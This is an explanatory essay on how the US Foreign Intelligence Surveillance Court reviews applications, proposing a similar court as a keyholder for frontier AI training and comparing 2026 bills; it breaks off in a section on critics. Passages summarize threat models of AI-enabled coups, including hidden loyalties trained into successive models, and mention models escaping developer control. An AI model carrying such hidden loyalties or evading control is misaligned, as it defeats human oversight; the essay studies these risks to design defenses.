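# Secret specialized courts as a model for authorizing frontier AI training

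## How the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court works

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, or FISC, is a US federal court in Washington, D.C. that rules in secret on government requests for national security surveillance. Congress created it in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA). Before the FBI taps the phone of a suspected spy inside the United States, the government must normally convince one of the court's judges that the law permits it. The suspect does not know of the request and has no lawyer present.

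The court reviews certain executive branch plans in secret and must approve them before they go ahead. Whether a similar court could veto frontier AI training, the very large computations that produce the most capable AI models, depends in part on what the government must submit to the court's judges and what effect a refusal has.

### Why Congress created the court

Presidents had long ordered national security wiretaps without asking a judge. The practice reached the Supreme Court in 1972 in *United States v. United States District Court*, known as *Keith* after the trial judge. The government had charged three people with conspiring to destroy government property, and one of them with dynamiting a CIA office. The defendants asked to see any material from electronic surveillance. According to the Court's opinion, the Attorney General, who had no warrant, answered with an affidavit stating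 that he had approved the wiretaps himself to protect the nation from domestic organizations.

The government lost the *Keith* case. *The Story of United States v. United States District Court (Keith)* quotes the justices' holding that executive discretion alone cannot guarantee the freedoms of the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. The justices also rejected the administration's argument that judges were unsuited to decide internal security matters. They refused to accept that such matters are "too subtle and complex for judicial evaluation", a line quoted at the top of Princeton University's *United States v. United States District Court*. The ruling applied only to domestic threats. The justices expressly left open what the president could do about foreign powers, according to OpenJurist's text of *Zweibon v. Mitchell*, a later appeals court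 decision.

Meanwhile, a Senate committee under Frank Church of Idaho was investigating how agencies had used their freedom. According to the U.S. Senate's history of the inquiry, the Church Committee interviewed about 800 witnesses and reviewed 110,000 documents before it published its final report in April 1976. It blamed no single party or administration, and it concluded that the intelligence agencies had undermined citizens' constitutional rights. The committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) found that agencies had investigated many Americans whom nobody suspected of a crime, and had regularly collected information about personal and political activities that was of no legitimate use to the government. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978*, the record of the hearings on the FISA bill, includes appendices that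 reprint further Church Committee findings on intrusive techniques and the political abuse of intelligence.

The law professor Laura Donohue (2021), in *The Evolution and Jurisprudence of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court*, traces the 1978 Act to both the years of hearings and the ruling in *Keith*. Congress meant the Act to be the only way to authorize domestic surveillance for foreign intelligence purposes, and it required court approval with one exception. Under the U.S. Code's *Electronic surveillance authorization without court order*, the Attorney General may certify, without a judge, up to a year of surveillance of channels that foreign powers use exclusively among themselves.

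A court of this kind can refuse only what the executive has to bring to it, as an early episode in Donohue's history shows. In 1980 the Justice Department began asking the court to approve physical searches as well as wiretaps. The next year, under a new administration, it filed another such application with a memorandum arguing that the court had no jurisdiction to grant it. The court agreed and declined, as the department expected. The refusal left the government with less supervision than an approval would have, because the executive remained free to search on its own claimed authority unless Congress changed the statute. Congress did so only in 1994, after the FBI had arrested Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who had spied for Moscow, and the Clinton administration had grown worried about the legality of the warrantless search of his home. The 1981 ruling was the only opinion the court made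 public between 1978 and 2001, a period in which it issued more than 14,000 orders.

### The judges and the Court of Review

The court consists of eleven judges from the federal district courts, which are the ordinary federal trial courts. The Chief Justice of the United States designates them under the U.S. Code. The president and the Senate have no vote on the assignment, though a president nominated each judge to the district bench and the Senate confirmed them. The judges must come from at least seven judicial circuits, and at least three must live within 20 miles of Washington, D.C., so that someone is available for urgent requests. Judges serve for at most seven years and cannot serve again. The court originally had seven members, and Congress raised the number to eleven in 2001, according to *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC)*, an overview by the privacy advocacy group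 EPIC.

Judges serve part-time, keeping their home courts and taking turns at a week of duty in Washington, according to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's public description of its work. A staff of lawyers supports them. Until 2009 the court was housed in the headquarters of the Justice Department, its main applicant. It then moved to a secure space in the federal courthouse, according to letters that Reggie Walton (2013), then its presiding judge, wrote in answer to questions from the Senate Judiciary Committee.

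The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review hears appeals from the FISC. The Chief Justice chooses its three judges from the district courts or the courts of appeals. When a FISC judge denies an application, the government can appeal to the Court of Review and then to the Supreme Court. The target of an approved order doesn't know about it and so cannot appeal, and ordinary approvals usually get no further review. However, a company that receives an order can contest it, and since 2015 the FISC has had to refer questions of law to the Court of Review when it believes they need a uniform answer or otherwise deserve review.

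### The path of an individual application

Most of the court's cases are requests for electronic surveillance or a physical search of a particular target. A request starts at an agency, typically with an FBI agent who has gathered facts about the target. A lawyer in the Office of Intelligence, part of the Justice Department's National Security Division, uses those facts to draft an application, and a federal officer swears to it.

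The U.S. Code requires the application to set out the facts behind the officer's belief that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one, and that a foreign power or its agent is using, or is about to use, the phone line, account or place the government wants to monitor. "Foreign power" covers foreign governments, related bodies and international terrorist groups. The application must also list every earlier FISA request involving the same people or places and the outcome of each. The latest major amendment of FISA, the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of 2024 (RISAA), requires the officer to certify that government lawyers know of everything that might reasonably call the application into question, and to include information that weighs against the application. If the target is a "US person", mainly a citizen or permanent resident, the application must also summarize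 the investigative techniques the agency has already tried.

The Attorney General approves the application, and a second senior official certifies that the information sought is foreign intelligence, that obtaining it is a significant purpose of the surveillance, and that normal investigative techniques could not reasonably obtain it. The president has designated several officials to make this certification, including the secretaries of state and defense and the directors of the FBI and the CIA.

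The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Rules of Procedure* (2010) require the government to submit a proposed application at least seven days before it wants a ruling, except in emergencies or where the court allows otherwise. Walton described this draft, also known as a "read copy", as nearly final, missing only the officials' signatures and accompanied by the orders the judge would sign. The government does not yet know which judge will read it. To prevent anyone from timing a request for a sympathetic judge, the court's staff withhold the duty judge's name until the close of business on the Friday before that judge's duty week.

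One of the court's staff lawyers, called legal advisors, then reviews the draft, telephones the Justice Department with questions, and writes the judge an analysis that sets out any weaknesses. Walton reported that staff spoke with the government every day and met its lawyers from two or three times a week to once or twice a month. RISAA made this kind of review a statutory duty for applications against US persons. An attorney designated by the presiding judge must assess in writing the evidence for probable cause and any material flaws, and recommend what the judge should do.

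The judge reads the draft and the analysis, and the staff tell the government what the judge is inclined to do. The judge may be inclined to approve the request without a hearing, ask for more facts, appoint an amicus (a security-cleared outside adviser), impose conditions, or deny some or all of the request. The government can then add facts, narrow the request, ask for a hearing, or drop the matter. Most of the bargaining therefore happens before the government submits a final application. The press derived an approval rate above 99 percent from the Attorney General's annual statistics, which count only final applications.

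The government must submit the signed, final application by 10 a.m. on the day of the ruling and note every change from the draft. If the judge holds a hearing, the Justice Department lawyer who prepared the application attends with an agency witness who knows the facts, and the judge may take testimony under oath. The hearing is *ex parte*, meaning only the government is present. Judges also review ordinary criminal wiretap applications in secret and without the suspect, and the FISC cites this parallel to defend its procedure.

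The judge decides whether the government's application supports the findings listed in the U.S. Code's *Issuance of order*, a narrower question than whether the surveillance is a good idea. The judge must find probable cause, a reasonable basis for belief that falls well short of proof, on both of the points above (who the target is, and who is using the line or place). The government's proposed minimization procedures, the rules that limit what agencies may keep and share about US persons, must meet the statutory definition. The paperwork must be complete and carry the Attorney General's approval. No US person may count as a foreign agent solely because of activities that the First Amendment protects.

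A judge who makes those findings "shall" enter the order, as requested or with modifications. The statute does not allow the judge to refuse because the surveillance seems pointless or imprudent. The senior official's certification, including the claim that ordinary methods would not work, gets only light review. If the target is a US person, the judge checks whether the certification is clearly erroneous. For any other target, the judge checks only that the certification is in the file. The judge decides probable cause from "the facts submitted by the applicant" and can demand more facts from the government, but has no investigators to find others.

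When a judge approves an application, the court issues two kinds of order, which EPIC calls primary and secondary. The primary order records the judge's findings. The secondary order directs a phone or internet company to help with the surveillance and keep it secret, and the government compensates the company. The judge may also shorten the surveillance period or add a supplemental order that requires the government to report back.

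A judge who denies a final application must immediately give each reason in writing. No other FISC judge sitting alone may hear the same application, and under the court's rules, any later submission on the matter goes back to the judge who denied it. On paper, a single judge can therefore block the surveillance unless the government persuades the full court or the Court of Review to overrule the denial.

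Approved surveillance runs for a limited time, which depends on the target. RISAA left the 90-day limit for Americans alone and lengthened others.

| Target | Longest order before April 2024 | Longest order now |
|---|---|---|
| US person acting as an agent of a foreign power | 90 days | 90 days |
| Non-US person acting as an agent of a foreign power | 120 days at first, up to one year on renewal | One year |
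| Foreign power | One year for some categories, 90 days at first for the rest | One year |

The change delays the judge's second review when the target is a foreigner under suspicion in the United States. The government used to have to return within four months with whatever the first order had produced, and only then could it ask for a full year. Now it can get the full year at the outset. When the target is itself a foreign power, the judge has little say over the length, because under the statute the order "shall" run for the period the government specifies, up to one year.

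To continue surveillance after an order expires, the government must apply again. If the target is a US person, the new application must summarize the intelligence the earlier order produced or explain why it produced none. The court keeps the staff analysis and the judge's notes from the previous application, so earlier doubts remain on file. Under the weekly rotation, a different judge often handled the renewal. The court says its judges review renewals as carefully as first applications. Under RISAA, the judge who issued the original order now rules on extensions for US-person targets where practicable. That judge knows the file better than a new judge would, but has to question their own earlier decision.

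### When the Attorney General acts first

In an emergency, the government does not have to submit a draft application seven days ahead or wait for a ruling before starting surveillance. The Attorney General may authorize it after reasonably determining that it is needed before an order can be obtained and that the facts would support an order. The Attorney General or a designee must tell a FISC judge at the time of the authorization, and a full application must follow as soon as practicable and within seven days. Minimization rules apply from the start.

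If the court issues no order, the surveillance must stop when the government has the information it wanted, when the judge denies the application, or when the seven days run out, whichever happens first. Because a denial cannot undo surveillance that has already happened, the statute limits how the government can use the information it gathered. The government may not use it as evidence or disclose it in any trial, hearing or other official proceeding. Officials also may not use or disclose information about a US person without that person's consent, unless the Attorney General approves because the information indicates a threat of death or serious bodily harm. The Attorney General, who ordered the surveillance, also assesses compliance with these limits.

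A second, shorter exception covers a foreigner whom an agency was lawfully monitoring abroad and who is later found in the United States. The agency may continue monitoring for up to 72 hours if its head determines that a gap would endanger someone's life or physical safety, but it must request emergency authorization during that time.

### Section 702: approving rules instead of targets

Congress designed the court in 1978 to grant or withhold something like a warrant, and since 2008 it has had a second job. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Bush administration ran a program code-named STELLARWIND, which intercepted phone calls and internet communications entirely outside FISA. From 2004, Justice Department lawyers tried to bring parts of the program under FISA, but Donohue explains that the statute assumed particular targets and was poorly suited to mass collection. Congress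 responded with the FISA Amendments Act of 2008. Its best-known provision, Section 702, covers foreigners abroad whose communications US companies carry or store.

Under the U.S. Code's *Procedures for targeting certain persons outside the United States*, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence jointly authorize the collection for up to a year at a time. They send the court a sworn certification that the program meets the legal requirements, along with three sets of rules. Targeting procedures govern how analysts decide whether someone is a foreigner outside the country. Minimization procedures limit what agencies keep and share. Querying procedures control searches of the collected material, including searches for information about Americans.

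Under Section 702, the judge checks that the certification contains every required element, that the targeting rules are reasonably designed to keep the collection aimed at people abroad, and that all three sets of rules comply with the statute and the Fourth Amendment. The certification need not name the facilities or places where collection will happen. In an individual case, a judge decides whether there is probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign agent. Under Section 702, analysts choose the targets using the court-approved rules, and no judge rules on any of them.

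This review takes more time and work than matters on the weekly docket. The government usually submits a draft about a month before the final version, several legal advisors work on it, and since 2024 the law has presumed that an amicus will take part. The court then has 30 days to rule, or up to 60 with an amicus, though a judge can extend the time for stated reasons. Whether or not the court approves, it must give its reasons in writing.

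A judge who finds a defect orders the government either to correct it within 30 days or to stop (or not start) the affected part of the program, rather than simply denying the request. If the government seeks a rehearing before the full court or appeals, the collection may continue in the meantime. The Court of Review has up to 60 days from the filing of an appeal to decide whether the correction must take effect while the case is pending. An authorization also stays in force past its end date if the government has applied to renew it and the court has not yet ruled. In urgent circumstances, the two officials can start collecting first and submit their certification up to seven days later.

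The two procedures therefore have opposite defaults. Except in emergencies, an individual wiretap does not begin until a judge signs off, so every day of delay is a day without surveillance. A Section 702 program that is already running continues while the judge deliberates, so delay hinders the government little. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that collection has continued even since the statute lapsed on 12 June 2026, because a one-year certification that the court approved in March remains valid.

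## What it would mean for a court to authorize AI training

A training authorization is the permission required to begin or continue a training run above a set size. Training needs compute, meaning specialized chips in data centers and the calculations they perform, so whoever controls the chips can enforce this requirement. A keyholder is a person or body whose consent is needed before the chips can start. A law can create a keyholder by punishing anyone who trains without consent, and a cryptographic lock can create one by keeping the chips from running without it.

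### Why anyone wants a keyholder

An ordinary safety regulator could deal with many of the dangers of AI, such as its helping someone make biological weapons. The argument for splitting control among several parties is based on a different danger, that the people in charge of the AI might use it to seize power.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a small group, or even one person, could use AI that surpasses top human experts to take over a state, including an established democracy. It considers leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely to do so. Until now, even dictators have depended on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse an order. If AI systems can do those jobs, a leader no longer needs these people to cooperate.

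This could happen in several ways. A head of state could staff the army and the government with AI systems that obey one person. A chief executive could have the company's AI systems build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, and each generation would pass it on until the military deployed a model that carried it. Or a few executives or officials could keep the strongest models to themselves and use them to plan strategy, design weapons and break into computer systems. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 an AI company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of a system as efficient as the human brain.

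A training authorization would most directly address hidden loyalties. They spread through training, so an outsider who must consent to each run can examine the data, the code and the people in charge before the next model exists. Davidson and colleagues recommend audits of models, training data and code, and they want developers to share information about how they use their compute. Requiring consent before training goes further. It would do little about leaders who hoard an existing model, since they need compute only to run it. To guard against that, authorization would have to cover large-scale use as well.

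Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many leaders would attempt this, and the dangers they describe depend on AI much more capable than the systems of early 2025. They also concede that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards while taking power, so a company's own safety staff, or an agency under the president, is a weak keyholder. The chief executive can overrule the staff, and the president can usually replace the head of the agency but cannot dismiss a federal judge.

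### Splitting the start switch

Anyone can copy data and software, but AI chips are physical objects, and a few companies dominate the key steps in making them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) adds that a large training run is hard to hide because it often needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. Outsiders can also measure how much calculation the chips do, according to the paper. One of the paper's ideas for using these facts is multiparty control, which would divide the "start switch" for large runs among several parties.

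The chips would enforce authorization through multisignature cryptography. Each keyholder has a private key, a number nobody else knows, and the chips store a matching public key. When the company submits a job, each keyholder who approves it uses their private key to compute a signature for that job. The chips check the signatures against the public keys and start the job only if every required signature is valid. Signing the actual program and its limits prevents the company from getting approval for a small job and then running a large one. If the keyholders sign only a description, someone still has to check that the chips are doing what the company described.

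Nuclear weapons offer a precedent in permissive action links, which are locks that only several authorized people together can open. Sastry and colleagues call similar locks on AI chips speculative and think that perhaps only extreme scenarios would justify them. As of 2024, nobody had shown that such locks would work reliably or withstand attack.

The paper names government regulators, independent auditors and an international body as possible keyholders. Giving a key to a court extends that proposal. If a company, a federal agency and a court each held a key, the voting rule would determine whether the court had any power.

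| Rule | Who can start the run | Who can block it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Any two of the three | Company and agency, company and court, or agency and court | Nobody |
| Court plus either of the others | Company and court, or agency and court | Court |
| Company and court, with no key for the agency | Company and court | Company or court |
| All three | Company, agency and court together | Any of them |

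A two-of-three rule is convenient because one lost key or absent signer doesn't block training. But if the court refuses, the company and the agency can sign together and start without it, so the court has a say only when the other two disagree. This is backwards if the worry is a coup, since a court matters most when company leaders and officials are acting together. The court has a veto only if no run can start without its signature.

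The other rules meet that test but have different drawbacks. "Court plus either" would let the court and the agency run a company's chips against its will. Removing the agency's key would leave fewer points at which a harmless run could stall, but the agency could no longer stop a dangerous run that the court had approved by mistake. If all three must sign, the court can never start a run by itself, so it can misuse its key only by refusing to sign or by demanding something in return.

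Requiring a court's cryptographic signature for a training run doesn't secure the court's veto if someone else can change that requirement. Sastry and colleagues describe chips whose rules a regulator could update remotely through firmware, the basic software built into a device. Whoever controls those updates could replace the court's public key or remove the signature check, so the court would have to sign firmware updates as well as training requests. A purely legal veto could similarly be weakened by its exceptions. A training law that copied FISA's emergency clause would let the executive branch start a run up to seven days before applying to a judge.

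Multiparty control makes it harder for one actor to take a step that affects everybody, but Sastry and colleagues warn that it could also concentrate enormous power in each party able to block a technical advance. They point out that well-intentioned vetoes have held up desirable projects in other fields. Parties with a veto also need enough information to judge a training run, and some of it is commercially sensitive. Sastry and colleagues suggest research into zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove a claim about its run without revealing the underlying data. Until such proofs work, somebody has to read the confidential information. FISC judges read secret files every week, which is one reason to consider their court as a model.

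### Orders and bills in 2026

Federal policy in the summer of 2026 leaned against requiring such permission. On 2 June, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which directs security agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

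Under the final executive order, nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for developing or releasing AI. Developers decide when to release a model, and the government has no veto, according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*. Some administration officials had compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press, but the FDA must approve new drugs before they are sold, and the order creates no such requirement for AI. This clause limits only what officials can do under the order, so Congress could still pass a licensing law.

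Ten days later, the Commerce Department restricted models made by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, according to MeriTalk. An account published by the office of Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, describes the action as a ban. Amazon had told the government that its researchers might have found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's model Fable. Anthropic said this appeared to have triggered the ban, but disputed how serious the findings were. Liccardo and three other House members from both parties wrote to the commerce secretary to ask what risk the department had seen.

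Judges did rule in a separate dispute over a Pentagon designation that restricted Anthropic on national security grounds. MeriTalk reports that a federal judge in California issued a preliminary injunction, while a federal appeals panel in Washington declined to halt the restrictions. Both courts ruled only after the Pentagon had made the designation and Anthropic had sued.

Several proposals in Congress would replace this improvisation with a statute. The one closest to a training authorization comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a pause on advanced AI development until a new federal agency is running and has set clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The proposal would also ban superintelligence outright, including AI able to overthrow the US government, and people who evade the pause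 or the ban would face up to 20 years in prison. The summary assigns the reviews to the agency and doesn't mention a court.

In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a more detailed bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists it as H.R. 9925, pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A large developer may not develop such a model without a current disclosure statement on file with the Commerce Department, and the fine for doing so is $10,000 a day. The statement covers only the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts, and nobody decides whether the training should go ahead, so filing it is not the same as getting permission to train.

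The bill's real power to stop a model is the emergency order, which the secretary of commerce could use to suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with certain weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The list does not include a seizure of power as such, and the definition excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, so it would not cover an official who used AI to gather power by legal means.

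Courts come late in this procedure. The secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, and it takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, which the secretary or a hearing officer conducts. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days, during which courts can review it only on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, where the judge may set it aside only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. If the secretary lets a provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, this ordinary review never takes place.

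The FRONTIER Act would also bind the president. Federal officials could limit a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through this procedure, and a developer could ask the court to block any attempt to bypass it. Officials would have to use the procedure to repeat the June action against Anthropic on that ground.

Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, have been negotiating a third proposal. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that, under the proposal, the government could block the release of certain unsafe models and the company could then challenge the decision in federal court. By mid-September, the negotiators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have. People who spoke to Gold for *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum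 on the Hill* (2026) considered the proposal the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027.

### Stop orders and start permissions

Anthropic has proposed involving a judge earlier than the House bill would. In June it asked Congress to require independent safety tests and to let the government block or delay deployments that pose catastrophic risks, Quartz (2026) reported. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), by October it was circulating a draft bill among lawmakers, and it confirmed this after Politico obtained the text.

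The terms appear in Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, which draws on Politico's report. The government could block a model's release or use only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Anthropic's June framework had also included AI that speeds up AI development itself. The 50-person and $1 billion thresholds resemble those in the FRONTIER Act. The Commerce Department could not block a model on its own authority, but would have to file a petition and persuade a federal judge. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

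The evidence would come largely from independent evaluators, whom the developer could pay as long as the fee did not depend on the result. They would have to report an imminent danger to the department within 72 hours. As Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) points out, the 72 hours would start when they completed their assessment, not when the danger first appeared.

Safety advocates objected that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop than the FRONTIER Act would. Stanciuc quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who called himself "viscerally angry". Shakeel Hashim, writing for the publication Transformer, in effect criticized the court requirement when he said that the draft made blocking a model much harder. He also criticized the lack of licensing for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected evaluators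 to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Anthropic told lawmakers that it would rewrite the bill's wording on preemption, the overriding of other laws, which it called imprecise.

Anthropic's draft lets a judge decide whether to stop a model's use, whereas a training authorization would require a judge to act before training could start. Delay would therefore burden different people. If a judge takes three weeks over a petition under the draft, the model can stay in use during that time, but if a request to train takes as long, the developer's chips sit idle. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary's order is already in force when the judge first sees it, so a slow court leaves the model suspended.

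Whether the government must seek a stop order or the company must seek permission also determines who loses when the evidence is evenly balanced. The Commerce Department would lose if it were seeking a stop order, because it would have to persuade the judge that harm was imminent. A company seeking permission would lose because it would have to show that its training run was acceptably safe. The company would also have to supply the facts, whereas a stop order depends on the government finding out about the danger first. Someone would still have to check what the company told the court.

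Stop orders have a deeper problem when applied to training, because there is no model to test before a run begins. Belfield (2024) observes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that governments often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even deployed it. The government could hardly prove that an untrained model posed an imminent danger. Anthropic's draft reportedly lets the judge suspend only release or use. The FRONTIER Act also covers development, but it still requires the risk to be present or impending.

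Belfield proposes phasing in a permission requirement for frontier training runs. Companies would first notify the government of planned runs, later submit a risk assessment before each one, and eventually need a regulator's preapproval. He compares this to the approval that regulators require for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. A run would not go ahead unless regulators were satisfied that its risks were low enough. Under a court model, a court would make that decision or review the regulator's.

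Start permissions also have drawbacks. They delay harmless runs along with dangerous ones, and they raise free-speech objections that a narrow stop order might avoid. The judge, like an agency, would have to rely on predictions because there would be no model to test yet. The judge could also hear weaker arguments. A company has every reason to fight a Commerce Department request to stop its model, so the judge can hear both sides. But if a company asks to start a run and the agency supports it, nobody at the hearing may have a reason to object. The FISC's hearings on individual surveillance orders are similarly one-sided, though there the government is the applicant.

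### A hypothetical application

Suppose a company wants to train a model with 10²⁷ operations on 100,000 chips, each sustaining 10¹⁵ operations a second. Together the chips perform 10²⁰ operations a second, so the run takes 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. The FRONTIER Act begins to apply at 10²⁶ operations, which the run passes on the twelfth day.

The law would require the company to get a judge's approval before training begins. Congress has written no such law, so the contents of the application below are inferred from the proposals above and from what FISA requires of the government.

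| Subject | What the company would state | What the order could require |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Planned operations, chips, sites and dates, plus the compute already spent on any model it builds on | A cap of 10²⁷ operations on the listed chips |
| People | Owners, the executives in charge, and everyone who can change the training or copy the model | Approval by two people from separate teams for each change to data or code |
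| Expected abilities | Forecasts from earlier models, including results that suggest danger | Tests at set points, and a pause if the model exceeds the forecast |
| Safety | A structured argument that the run is acceptably safe | Access to the model and its records for an independent evaluator |
| Security | Protection against theft by insiders, criminals and foreign states | A minimum level of security before the start |
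| Loyalty | Whose instructions the model will follow, and how the company will search for hidden loyalties | An outside audit of the model, data and code |
| Later use | Who in the company and the government will have access | No internal use until the court has the test results |
| History | Earlier applications and their outcomes | Prompt reports of any breach of the order |

The entries on safety, security and expected abilities follow Belfield, who wants developers to submit this kind of evidence along with their plans for testing. The loyalty audit comes from Davidson and colleagues. The history entry and the duty to include results that suggest danger come from FISA.

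Some of these statements are much easier to check than others. Chips and operations can be measured. Belfield describes one method, in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared run. The count must include earlier work, or a company could split one large run into several small ones. The FRONTIER Act deals with this by adding the compute from later fine-tuning and other substantial modifications to that of the original run. There is no comparable way to measure the abilities of a model that has not been trained yet.

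A condition can also amount to a refusal if no applicant can meet it. Belfield cites the research organization RAND's scale of five security levels and reports that in 2024 no company met the third, which is roughly the level needed to keep out criminal syndicates. A judge who required that level in 2024 would have blocked every applicant.

Congress would also have to specify what the judge must decide, as it did when it listed the findings a FISC judge must make. A training law could require the judge to decide whether the company has shown the run to be acceptably safe. Or it could use the standard in the FRONTIER Act, which calls risk mitigation acceptable when a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The judge would then have to weigh the value of a technology against the chance of mass death, a far broader question than the FISC's question of whether someone is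 probably a foreign agent.

The length of the order also matters. If the judge gave the company 90 days, FISA's limit for surveillance of Americans, the company would have to return once, with 78 percent of the run complete. By then it would have spent most of the money, so a refusal would be painful for the company. With 30-day orders, it would return when the run was 26, 52 and 78 percent complete. Sastry and colleagues describe enforcing such limits with a digital license on each chip, which a regulator renews periodically. When the license expires, the chip stops working or slows down. If renewal also needed the court's signature, the run would halt whenever the judge declined to sign.

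Faster computing would shorten the time available for these checks. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company will be able to perform about 10²³ operations a second. If it devoted all of that capacity to the hypothetical run, the run would take less than three hours. An order would then have to set its checkpoints by the number of operations completed, because the run would end before a judge could hold a hearing.

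## Three views of the court as a model

Judges, lawyers and civil liberties advocates who know the surveillance court well disagree about whether it restrains the government. Its defenders think it does, because independent judges make agencies improve or drop weak requests. Its critics think it mostly gives legal authority to surveillance the executive branch has already decided on. James Robertson, a former judge of the court, trusted judges to rule on one target at a time but not to approve whole programs. None of them was writing about AI training, so their arguments apply to a training court only by inference.

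### The court as a real check

Judge James Boasberg served on the court from 2014 to 2021, for part of that time as presiding judge. At a privacy conference in Washington on 30 March 2026, he denied that it was a "rubber stamp". According to MLex (2026), he said that judges ask agents how they know that a suspect, and not the suspect's wife, will use a particular computer, or that a contact was not innocent. He also said that about one application in five has to change before a judge approves it.

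Boasberg's position illustrates the value of life tenure. President Trump had called for Boasberg's impeachment over an immigration case, and Chief Justice John Roberts had issued a statement defending him. Boasberg was still chief judge of the federal trial court in Washington when he spoke at the conference, because only Congress can remove a federal judge. FISC judges are also limited to a single term, so they have no reappointment to hope for.

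Defenders can also argue that judges who have read many secret applications are less likely to be swayed just because evidence is classified. *What Went Wrong With the FISA Court* (Goitein and Patel 2015), which is critical of the court, reports that Congress expected a specialized court to put national security claims in better perspective than judges who never handled such cases.

The procedure makes named people answerable for what the judge reads. An officer swears to the facts, and senior officials sign the final application. In his July 2013 letter to the Senate, Walton wrote that the court may also ask how the government carried out an earlier order, particularly if it had not fully complied. The court gave requests for bulk phone records a longer and more exacting review than ordinary applications. The government altered many applications before filing them and withheld others, often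 after learning that a judge would not approve them.

In 2014 Conor Clarke, in *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?*, explained why the government's almost unbroken record of approvals proves little about whether the court is strict or lax. Each request uses an agency's time, money and credibility with judges it will meet again, so the agency has no reason to file one it expects to lose. Government lawyers can also predict rulings unusually well, because they appear before the court constantly and the judge tells them the likely outcome in doubtful cases. Clarke suggests that without this signal they might file requests with an 80 or 90 percent chance of success and lose some of them. Instead, they either strengthen a doubtful request or drop it.

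Clarke only partly supports the court's defenders. He calls some of the judges' own explanations for the approval rate "simply wrong" and accepts that secret opinions and one-sided hearings are reasonable grounds for concern. His argument removes a piece of evidence against the court but doesn't show that the judges are strict.

Others defend the court by comparing it with what came before. After *The Wall Street Journal* called for the court's abolition in May 2020, an essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law cited COINTELPRO, the FBI's secret campaign against domestic political groups, as a symbol of the years when the executive conducted intelligence surveillance at its own discretion. The court can also act after it has approved surveillance. A chapter published by the law firm Alston & Bird concludes that the court imposes significant penalties for noncompliance, and describes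 how the National Security Agency (NSA) changed one program and deleted data in response.

If the defenders are right, a training court could work much the same way. A company would submit a draft, technical staff would question it, and the judge might ask for better security or a smaller run before ruling. Outright refusals would be rare, but that would not mean the court had failed.

However, part of Clarke's explanation fits AI companies poorly. A company gains by applying whenever the value of the run, multiplied by the chance of approval, exceeds the cost of the application. If the application costs $5 million to prepare and the run is worth $1 billion to the company, applying is worthwhile at any chance above 0.5 percent, so the cost would discourage very few weak requests. The first applicants would also have no earlier rulings to learn from, whereas the government had made 33,900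 requests to the FISC by the end of 2012.

A training court that gave no feedback before ruling might therefore refuse quite often. If it commented on drafts, its approval rate could soon look like the FISC's. Outsiders could judge its strictness only if someone published how applications changed between draft and final versions and how many drafts companies abandoned.

### The court as legal cover

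In their report for the Brennan Center for Justice at New York University, Elizabeth Goitein and Faiza Patel begin with how the government used the court's approval. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former government contractor, revealed that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. President Barack Obama and senior intelligence officials defended the collection by pointing out that the court had approved it.

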